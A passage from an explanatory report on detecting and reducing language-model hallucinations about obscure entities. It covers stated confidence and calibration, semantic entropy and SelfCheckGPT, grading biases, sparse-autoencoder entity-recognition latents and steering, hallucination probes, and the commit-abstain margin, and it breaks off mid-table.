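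The method reduces the effect of wording, because "5 March" and "March 5" make the same claim and should get similar verdicts. It adds no new knowledge, so if a model answered "Polish" because a name sounds Polish, the same association is likely to make it judge that answer true. The check works better when the model can recognise that its answer is poor, for instance because reading the whole answer leads it to recall a fact that contradicts it.

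### Confidence stated in numbers

A user can also prompt the model to give a numerical confidence score with its answer. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model that produces text. But the model generates the score the same way it generates any other text, so a score of 0.9 may not match a 90% chance of being right.

Zong and colleagues tested two confidence scores, the model's stated confidence and its token probability, on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions built from facts in Wikidata. They let GPT-4o mini say "I don't know" but then had it give a best guess with a confidence, so that they could score every question. It got 62% of them wrong. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. This average, called the expected calibration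 error, was about 0.39 for stated confidence and 0.41 for token probability. Nearly all of the gap is probably overconfidence, in which case GPT-4o mini's stated confidence averaged about 0.77, compared with an accuracy of 0.38.

The correlation between the two scores was about 0.54. Paraphrasing the prompt or asking for a number from 0 to 20 or 0 to 100 made little difference to stated confidence, so the numbers are fairly stable. However, they are too high and bunched together. Most of the answers that GPT-4o mini chose to give, including many wrong ones, had a confidence near 0.9 or 1, and no threshold can separate two answers with the same number.

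Zong and colleagues also compared the most popular third of PopQA with the least popular third. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 54% on common facts to 21% on rare ones, and its calibration error rose from 0.26 to 0.48. If we again treat the error as overconfidence, the model's stated confidence fell by only about 11 percentage points while its accuracy fell by 33. GPT-5 mini's calibration error was lower, at 0.07 on common facts and 0.20 on rare ones. However, they measured the popularity of the answer, such as a film's director, rather than the film in the question, so a question about an obscure film by a famous director would count as common.

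Badly calibrated confidence scores can still rank answers usefully. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the PopQA questions when simply asked, and 53% of its answers were wrong. Showing only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence reduced the error rate to 32%. (The appendix lists the identifier of GPT-5.5 for these runs without explanation, so it is unclear which model produced them.) Zong and colleagues ranked Llama 3 8B's answers by stated confidence and by token probability. At 45% coverage, the shown answers were wrong 57% of the time when ranked by stated confidence and 61% of the time when ranked by token probability.

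On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of factual questions, ranking answers by confidence helped much less. GPT-5 mini got 87% of its answers wrong, and keeping the most confident three-quarters lowered that only to 85%. When a model gets very few questions right, most of its top-ranked answers are wrong even if the ranking is fairly good.

Zong and colleagues propose I-CALM, which uses the prompt to have the model decide when to abstain. They ask the model for its confidence and tell it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If p is the probability of being right, answering has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. The payoffs therefore imply a threshold of 70% for answering.

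The I-CALM paper compared its method with a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage. The measure was the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. I-CALM raised it from 0.28 to 0.49 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.33 to 0.38 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.44 for GPT-5 mini. The reported average improvement of 28.7% therefore comes mostly from Llama, the weakest of the three models.

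Asking for a number matters even though the number is unreliable. Without this request, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and the extra abstentions included many questions the model would have answered correctly. Without the payoffs, coverage rose to 76%, and the share of shown answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%.

However, GPT-5 mini did not abstain as often as the payoffs warranted. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 means the model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right, but the share of shown answers that were wrong stayed at 42% to 43%. A reward of 40 points for "I don't know" makes abstaining the better choice every time, yet the model still showed 68% of its correct answers. Announcing a payoff can make a model more cautious, but developers can't rely on it to set a confidence threshold.

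### Agreement between repeated answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which shows that at least two were wrong. Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023 to look for errors in longer answers using this kind of disagreement. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the steps. The model first writes a main answer by always choosing the most likely token, then writes several more with random sampling. Software splits the main answer into sentences and compares each one with every sampled answer, for example by using a second model to estimate whether the two contradict each other.

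Suppose a biography gives 2008 as the year of someone's doctorate, and six out of ten sampled biographies give other years. If each contradiction counts as 1, the sentence gets a score of 0.6, where higher means more suspicious. These scores can show which sentence needs checking. The method also takes a lot of computation, because checking a ten-sentence biography requires ten extra biographies and a hundred comparisons.

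Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning for the answer as a whole. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a hallucination detector in *Nature* in 2024. The system samples several answers to the same question and puts two answers in the same cluster if each one implies the other. "5 March" and "March 5" go together, so different wordings no longer look like doubt about the fact. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each cluster, then

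semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

The original version weights the answers by their probabilities, but counting them is almost as simple and needs only their text. Here are three made-up cases with ten samples each.

| Question | Sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Is the most common answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday of an obscure person | ten different dates | 2.30 | no |
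| Birthday of a familiar person | the same date nine times, another date once | 0.33 | yes |
| Nationality of an obscure person | "Polish" nine times, "Czech" once | 0.33 | no, the person is Canadian |

In the first case each cluster has a share of 0.1, so the entropy is −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1, which equals ln 10, or about 2.30. In the other two it is −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about 0.33. With a cut-off of 1, the system would withhold the first answer and show the other two. It would catch the made-up birthday but miss the made-up nationality, because the model inferred "Polish" from the sound of the name and made nearly the same inference every time. Taking more samples would not help, because it would only measure more precisely how often the model says "Polish".

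Clustering can also separate answers that are all true. "Kraków" implies "Poland", but not the reverse, so a model that answers a question about a birthplace sometimes with the city and sometimes with the country gets a higher entropy. If all ten samples say "I don't know", the entropy is zero, the same as for ten matching answers, so a system needs to identify abstentions separately before it treats low entropy as a reason to show an answer.

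Sampling takes the most computation, since generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports that a Bayesian estimator reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to score each claim in an answer separately. It compares the claim with 25 sampled answers and sorts these into three clusters, according to whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. As described, the method gives an entropy of zero whenever all 25 samples fall into one cluster, so a claim that every sample contradicts gets the same score as one that every sample supports. The score is also zero when no other sample mentions the claim, which is quite likely for a fabricated detail about an obscure person, such as an award. Counting how many samples support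 the claim would avoid both problems.

### Wrong answers that the model repeats

The made-up nationality is the kind of error that Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using two question sets, TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science). For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They then measured how well several scores separated each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

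| Score | TriviaQA, errors that vary | TriviaQA, repeated errors | SciQ, errors that vary | SciQ, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three scores when the errors varied across samples and no better than chance when they didn't. The chance-level result follows almost entirely from the definition. If every sample repeats the same error, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. At best the correct answers tie with the errors, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The figures for the other two scores are more informative because the definition didn't force them down. P(True) kept some ability to detect repeated errors, more on TriviaQA than on SciQ.

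The choice between these scores therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are repeated. If the correct answers are comparable across the two groups, the AUROC for a mixture of errors is a weighted average of the figures in the table. On TriviaQA, P(True) would have a higher AUROC than semantic entropy once repeated errors made up more than about 23% of all errors. The share of repeated errors is probably low for exact dates of birth and higher for nationalities or professions, which a model can guess from a name.

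Repeated errors may make up a larger share of errors in larger models. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about the same number of repeated ones, or slightly more. They sampled with less randomness than is usual for SelfCheckGPT, which makes repetition more likely, so the exact counts depend on that setting.

According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, a subset of hallucinations, and did not claim that it detects every error. Confabulations are arbitrary errors, such as a made-up birthday, which change from one sample to the next. A consistent guess based on the sound of a name is therefore not a confabulation.

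Asking a different model might reveal some of the errors that the first model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer. But these were trivia and science questions. When asked about an unfamiliar person, two models could easily agree that the name sounds Polish.

### How well the scores rank answers

Comparisons of several methods differ on which is best. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) uses questions about the contents of tables, and its best-performing score depended on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 and P(True) 0.57, while semantic entropy and a simpler measure of agreement both had about 0.74 to 0.75. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence had 0.81 and P(True) only 0.51.

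Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming. Two methods that measure the similarity between sampled answers did best overall, though results varied with the task and with whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. *BEACON* (2026) reports much less favourable results, with an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for a version of SelfCheckGPT. These figures come from the developers of a competing detector, who used their own benchmark and tested stand-ins for SelfCheckGPT instead of the original program, so the comparison is weak evidence against SelfCheckGPT.

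None of these results shows how the AUROC changes as entities become more obscure. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports this for biographies, but for a detector trained on signals inside the model. Its AUROC was 0.937 for people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 10,000 views a month, less than two points below the figure for those with more than 100,000. The test set was balanced so that famous and obscure people had similar average uncertainty, which may have made the gap smaller than it would be in practice. There is no reason to assume that the AUROC of output scores would fall as little for obscure people, because these scores often give high confidence to a popular wrong answer.

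A score can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't depend on the model's answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions whose difficulty varied evenly from certain success to certain failure. A score based only on each question's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost perfect calibration. Such a score is useful for deciding whether to abstain, but it can't be used to choose between two candidate birthplaces for the same person, or to detect a wrong answer to a question that looks easy, such as one about a person with a famous namesake. When Xia and colleagues tested real scores, most of them changed too little when the meaning of the answer changed.

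### How grading can inflate the results

The reliability of an AUROC depends on how accurately the answers were graded. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on confidence scores for generated text and found that 61 used automatic graders. Only 14 of those 61 compared the grader with human judgement. Some graders look for matching text. Ni and colleagues, for example, count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, so a model could pass by naming two performers when only one is right.

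*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) argues that grading answers by word overlap makes hallucination detectors look better than they are. Every detector it tested performed much worse when the answers were graded instead by a language model that had been checked against human judgements. The paper also found that response length alone was an effective detector.

Answer length can affect both the grade and the confidence score. Suppose the reference answer is "Kraków" and a model writes a long, correct sentence about where the person was born. The extra words reduce the overlap with the reference, so the grader may mark the sentence wrong. A score computed as the product of the token probabilities is also lower for a long sentence. The score then appears to have detected an error, although it only reflects the answer's length.

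Grading errors unrelated to the confidence score instead pull its AUROC toward 0.5. If 20% of the answers marked right are really wrong, and 20% of those marked wrong are really right, an AUROC of A becomes 0.5 + 0.6 × (A − 0.5). A good score drops from 0.90 to 0.74, and a poor one from 0.60 to 0.56. The order stays the same, but the difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18. A worse score can rank above a better one only if the grader's errors are related to the scores, as they are with length.

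Ilia and Aziz found that the ranking of confidence scores often does change with the grader. They had people grade four small models' answers to 300 questions, then ranked seven confidence scores using the human grades and again using various automatic ones. Under the worst automatic graders, the score that ranked best by the human grades fell to an average rank between fourth and seventh in 9 of 12 combinations of model and question set. In the other three, the best score was based on the answer's probability and kept an average rank of about first or second. This fits the explanation based on length, since grading by word overlap would favour such scores.

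With good graders, the score that was actually best had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3, so the criticism applies mainly to poor graders. Length may also be a real signal, because a model may write more when it lacks a direct answer. *The Illusion of Progress* acknowledges that long answers can be accurate and that language models used as graders have their own biases. Ilia and Aziz cite a proposal by Ielanskyi and colleagues to combine several graders so that their biases partly cancel out, but this would do little to reduce a bias they all share.

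Even with human grades, no score was best everywhere. Five scores came first in at least one of the 12 combinations, but semantic entropy never did. A measure of how rarely the sampled answers contradict the original one came first three times and last twice. With only 100 questions in each set, some of these differences are probably noise. The sample is large enough to show that a grader is bad, but choosing between scores with similar AUROCs would take more questions, preferably about the kinds of people and things users will ask about.

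## Signals inside the model that mark a name as known or unknown

If a model answers "Polish" every time because a name sounds Polish, comparing its answers won't show that it is guessing. Its internal computation might show this, because the model may process a name that appeared in thousands of training documents differently from one that never appeared. Researchers who can run the model themselves can look for this difference directly.

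### Hidden states, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that later layers use. A hidden state can depend only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the hidden state at the last token of a name can represent the whole name but is unaffected by the words that follow.

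A *linear probe* is a small classifier that reads one hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. If h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, such as hidden states from correct and fabricated answers, and leave the model unchanged. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information that distinguishes the labelled groups, though the model may not use it.

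A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labels, that converts each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of nonzero entries. Each entry is a *latent*. When a latent is active (above zero), it adds a fixed pattern, its *direction*, to the rebuilt hidden state. Many latents each respond to one recognisable kind of text, so researchers can search for one that responds to unfamiliar names.

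### Latents that respond to unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of such latents. The researchers took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, complete statements about them, such as one naming a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. All the entities are real, so the unknown ones are obscure rather than invented.

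They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name and gave every latent a separation score:

score for "unknown" = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active).

A latent's score for "unknown" is the share of unknown names it is active on minus the share of known names it is active on, so a latent active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.70. The score for "known" is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find latents that work for any kind of entity, Ferrando and colleagues ranked them by their lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" latent responds to "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" latent responds to "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist.

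The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until around layer 9 and then levelled off. A likely reason is that a signal for whether the model recognises a name would be most useful between two steps. First, the early layers merge the tokens of the name into the last one. Until they do, the hidden state at "Jordan" may represent little more than a common surname. Later, attention heads (parts that move information between tokens) in layers such as 18 and 20 fetch facts about the entity.

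Discarding the middle cases makes the separation look better than it would be in use. Suppose the latent that scores 0.70 is active on 45% of the discarded entities, and that these are as numerous as each of the other two groups. Counting them as known raises the share of known entities that activate the latent from 10% to 27.5%, while counting them as unknown lowers the share of unknown entities that activate it from 80% to 62.5%. Either way, the score drops to about 0.53. A question-answering system also has to handle these entities, which include many of the hardest cases, such as a footballer whose team the model can recall but whose birthday it cannot.

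The labels also contain some errors. A model can often guess a city's country from its name, so some entities may be labeled known because of lucky guesses. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted a reasonable separation rather than a perfect one.

They also tried the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and added a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, to this test. The table shows how often each latent was active.

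| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| "Known" | 6% | 22% | 13% |

A system that abstained only when the "unknown" latent was active would answer questions about 24% to 47% of these songs. Answering only when the "known" latent was active would reduce that share to 6% to 22%, but the system would also withhold answers about any familiar song that failed to activate the latent. Some of the new titles may match those of older songs and so have appeared in the model's training data.

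Another possible explanation is that the latents only reflect how predictable a token is, since the words of a famous title are easier to predict than those of an obscure one. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a latent's activity and the probability of the token. These low correlations are limited evidence against the explanation, because a latent that is rarely active is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. The "known" latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If we treat it as either on or off, its correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens it is active on are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than average. The "unknown" latent had a correlation of about zero, which is better evidence that it responds to something other than predictability.

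### Changing the signal to change the answer

To find out whether a model uses a latent, researchers can change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. This is called steering. If x is the hidden state, d the latent's direction and α the strength of the push, the new hidden state is

x + αd.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. The model declined some of them without steering and nearly all of them when the researchers added the "unknown" direction. With that direction added, it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the weights to stop every part of the model from writing in that direction. Raising the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model fabricate an answer about Wilson Brown, a player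 who does not exist.

The researchers found these latents in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. The latents also affect the chat model, which suggests that the training to decline used a signal already present in the base model.

However, the added vector was very large, about twice the length of the hidden state. The experiment shows that the direction can cause a refusal, but a latent at its normal strength may have much less influence. Stronger steering also does not make the model steadily more cautious. When asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. With steering at a strength of 400, it responded that it could find no information about him, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player.

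The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, raising the "known" latent did not reduce refusals. Testing three small models is not enough to establish whether the effect keeps weakening with size, but the strongest result may not carry over to a large commercial model.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of how the latents act. The attention heads that retrieve facts normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the "unknown" latent reduced this attention even for known names, so less information about the entity reached the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The evidence was again weaker for Gemma 2 9B, whose top "unknown" latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons, though its second-ranked latent did so in nine.

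A model may have an internal signal that marks a name as known or unknown and still fail to report it. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", even for unknown entities, and steering changed this only slightly. This is a reason to be careful about relying on the safeguard of first asking a model whether it knows a name.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

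Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how internal features, which play much the same role as latents, raise or lower one another's activity. They found that Claude declines to answer by default, because a group of features that is active for any question pushes it to say it has too little information. When the question is about someone familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default and Claude answers. The name "Michael Batkin" does not activate them, so Claude declines to name his sport.

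The researchers tested this account by activating the "known answer" features when they asked Claude about Batkin. Claude then said fairly consistently that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. According to Anthropic, Claude may recognise a name but know nothing else about the person, and recognition alone can be enough to suppress its default of declining to answer. Claude then produces a plausible answer. For instance, a model might recognise the name of a computer scientist and credit them with a famous paper that somebody else wrote.

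A niche artist's name may likewise be just familiar enough to suppress the default, which would help explain why models in the *HalluHard* tests fabricated more about niche works than about invented ones. Nobody has shown that this happened in those tests, which used other models.

Anthropic's study examined particular prompts in one model, and the company says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The study shows that such a mechanism exists, but not how many of Claude's fabrications it causes. Other models may have a much weaker default of declining to answer. Gemma 3 12B, for example, fabricated answers to most of the questions in *PhantomBench*.

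When a name comes before the question about it, a signal read at the name cannot show whether the model has learned the particular fact requested. In the statements that Ferrando and colleagues used to find their latents, the entity comes before the attribute. A hidden state cannot depend on later words, so the "known" latent has the same value at a film's title whether the attribute that follows is the director or the running time.

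To find a signal about the particular answer, they read the hidden state after the whole question, at a marker just before the model begins its response. They left out questions that the model declined and looked for latents whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.73. That is modest, but it comes from a single latent that the autoencoder learned without labels. A probe trained on labelled answers should do better. The same latent is also active on news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general.

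### Scoring names and dates as the model writes them

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find fabricated names, dates and citations inside long answers. They needed a label for every token, which existing question sets do not provide, so they built their own set. They asked models for detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, research papers and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the names, dates and similar items in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and marked each item as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two counted as hallucinated, and each token in an item took that item's label.

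These labels are useful but noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Counting items with too little evidence as hallucinated especially affects results for obscure people. A true birthday that the search can't find on any web page will count as fabricated in both training and testing. A probe could therefore be scored as correct for flagging details merely because they are obscure.

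The probe reads each token's hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers and gives the probability that the token belongs to a fabricated item. The item's score is the highest among its tokens, because an average would dilute the signal when only part of an item is wrong, as the "02" in "born in 2002" might be. Training starts by scoring every token separately and gradually shifts to using the highest score in each item, so that one high-scoring token is enough to flag a fabrication, but every token in a supported item must score low.

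A stronger version of the probe also trains adapters, small additions to the model's layers that help make the signal easier to detect. Adapters can change the model's answers, so Obeso and colleagues penalised differences from the original model's output. With this penalty, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama 3.1 8B, and the output barely changed.

The table compares the probes with semantic entropy on Llama 3.3 70B, using AUROC.

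| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes have their clearest advantage on long answers. The researchers had to adapt semantic entropy, which was designed for short answers, so a version built for long ones might do better. On short answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored 0.92, slightly below the 0.94 for a much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token.

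A probe's performance also depends on the length of the answers it was trained on. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on short ones by less than 0.05. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to label.

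An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many mistakes. With the threshold set to flag 10% of supported items, the probe with adapters found about 70% of the fabricated ones. At those rates, in a long answer with 20 fabricated and 80 supported items, it would catch about 14 fabrications, miss 6 and raise 8 false alarms, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to decide when to abstain. The system stops writing and outputs "I don't know" as soon as any token's score exceeds a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally answered about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing fabrications meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which would leave fewer than 12 per hundred questions. The researchers call this impractical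 for real use.

### The choice between answering and abstaining

A system could also look at the model's preference just before it writes the first word. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, divided the vocabulary in two. One part contains 17 tokens that often begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". All other tokens count as starting an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

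Δ = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token).

A margin of zero or more means that the best answering token is at least as likely as the best abstaining one. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as likely, since a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were responses that began like an answer but ended up abstaining.

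Nguyen and colleagues found that the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 depending on the model and question set. The margin usually favoured answering less strongly when a question was unanswerable, but the difference was often too small to make the models abstain. On average, it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

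To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to open all the gates and once with pressure to close them. Parts whose gates stay open despite pressure to close promote answering, and parts whose gates stay closed despite pressure to open promote abstention. Together, these parts form the "circuit", which makes up a median of 5.2% of the parts tested.

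The parts that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention, which are often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer that has already built up. When the researchers greatly amplified the answering parts, the models almost never declined an answerable question. But the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstaining parts were amplified by a factor of as much as 1,000.

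This looks quite different from Anthropic's description of Claude, in which the model declines to answer by default and recognizing a name overrides that default. Both accounts could be right, since the studies used different models and different kinds of questions. But developers should not assume that all models abstain, or fail to abstain, for the same reason.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on how much each part of the circuit contributes to the margin. Its choices between answering and abstaining were correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than those of a rule based on the sign of the margin. It also cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions.

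Selecting the right parts mattered, since a classifier that used the same number of parts from outside the circuit was right only 69% of the time, about the same as the simple rule. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole hidden states, reached 79%, so most of the improvement is available without finding the circuit. Some of the improvement may also come from the threshold, which the researchers tuned for the classifier but left at zero for the margin.

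None of the three question sets tests unfamiliar names. KUQ contains questions about things nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events. In SQuAD 2.0, the model gets a passage that does not contain the answer, and in MuSiQue, one of the documents needed to work out the answer is missing. A model can often recognise a question about the future as unanswerable from its wording, and it can check whether a passage contains an answer. Neither ability helps with "Where was Leo Barnhorst born?", which has an answer that the model hasn't learned.

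The classifier also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two question sets not used in training, but these contain similar kinds of unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues say they do not address wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most fabrications about obscure people. The 12.2-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would prevent such fabrications.

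### Familiarity or truth

The main objection to all these signals is that they may track familiarity rather than truth. In the ten made-up questions at the start, a pure familiarity detector would flag both invented entities. But it would pass two wrong answers, one about a person with a better-known namesake and one about a familiar entity. It would also tend to withhold the two correct answers about obscure entities.

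This describes the "known" and "unknown" latents fairly well, since they respond to a name, and the model may recognise the name but lack the requested fact. The latents may also respond the same way whether or not the model's stored facts are correct.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a small experiment in which the model, when prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering also worked on this false fact.

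The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained also worked on text written by other models, with an AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A model reading an answer has no record of whether its author was guessing, so the probes must be using something else, such as how well a detail fits the reading model's knowledge.

Every probe also did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state correct facts that a smaller model doesn't know enough to verify. If so, the probes are mistaking some unfamiliar truths for fabrications, which would support the objection. Larger models may also make subtler errors, which would lower the scores too.

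The probes are also weak at detecting false relations between real things. A biography that places a real researcher at a real university where she never worked contains no made-up name to detect. Obeso and colleagues list this as a core limitation, though their labels sometimes cover whole phrases and so include some of these errors. The false postdoctoral positions in Martin Monperrus's biographies were such errors.

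Other results suggest that the probes detect more than familiarity. Wrong trivia answers usually name real and often famous things, yet the probe with adapters had an AUROC of 0.98 on TriviaQA. However, its training included trivia questions, so it may have learned which questions are hard. The probes also detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which contain no unfamiliar names. But a solution's score is the highest score among its tokens, so longer solutions tend to score higher, and hard problems often need longer solutions.

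The *SpanUQ* detector did almost as well on biographies of obscure people as on those of famous ones. A detector that only measured fame would have had trouble separating true from false claims within either group.

The objection therefore seems largely right about latents that respond to names, but too strong for probes trained on labelled answers. A good test would compare facts the model knows about a person with facts it gets wrong about the same person. A familiarity detector would score close to 0.5 on this test, even if it did well on a mixture of famous and obscure people.

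### What access each method needs

Most of these methods need a model whose weights are available, or the cooperation of the company that runs it.

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| "Known" and "unknown" latents | hidden states at the name | a sparse autoencoder for that model |
| Steering | ability to change hidden states | the same, plus a choice of strength |
| Anthropic's circuit tracing | all internal activity | hours of human work for each short prompt |
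| Linear probe | hidden states at one layer | labelled answers |
| Probe with adapters | the weights | labelled answers and further training |
| Commit-abstain margin | logits for the first token | a list of abstaining tokens |
| Classifier on the circuit | output of individual parts | gate training and labelled questions |

The margin requires the least access to the model. It can be computed from the log probabilities of tokens, because the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. However, the service has to return log probabilities for enough tokens to include an abstaining one, and some commercial models return no log probabilities. The margin may also be less informative for a model that writes out its reasoning first, since its first token begins the reasoning rather than the answer.

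A linear probe takes little extra compute because it reads hidden states that the model computes anyway, whereas semantic entropy requires the model to generate several extra answers. Most of the effort goes into labelling the training data, but Obeso and colleagues have published theirs, and a probe for one model performed about as well when trained on another model's labelled answers as when trained on answers from the model it was probing.

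Their results also suggest that a user can check a closed model by passing its finished answer through an open model and running the probe there. This takes extra compute and is likely to work worst when the closed model is much larger, because the open model will then have learned fewer of the facts being checked.

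## Turning a score into a probability of being right

A threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if the scores are well calibrated, and raw scores rarely are. On PopQA, for example, GPT-4o mini's stated confidence was probably about twice its accuracy. Calibration adjusts the scores to match results on questions with known answers. It usually leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it usually won't fix a score that ranks them badly.

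### Ranking and probability

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. Score A is 0.95 for every right answer and 0.85 for every wrong one. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but a system that shows answers scoring above 0.7 would show all five wrong ones. Score B is 0.5 for all ten answers. It is perfectly calibrated, since half of the answers are right, but it doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

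The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, measures only calibration.

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability given to an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

| Score | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
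| A | 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
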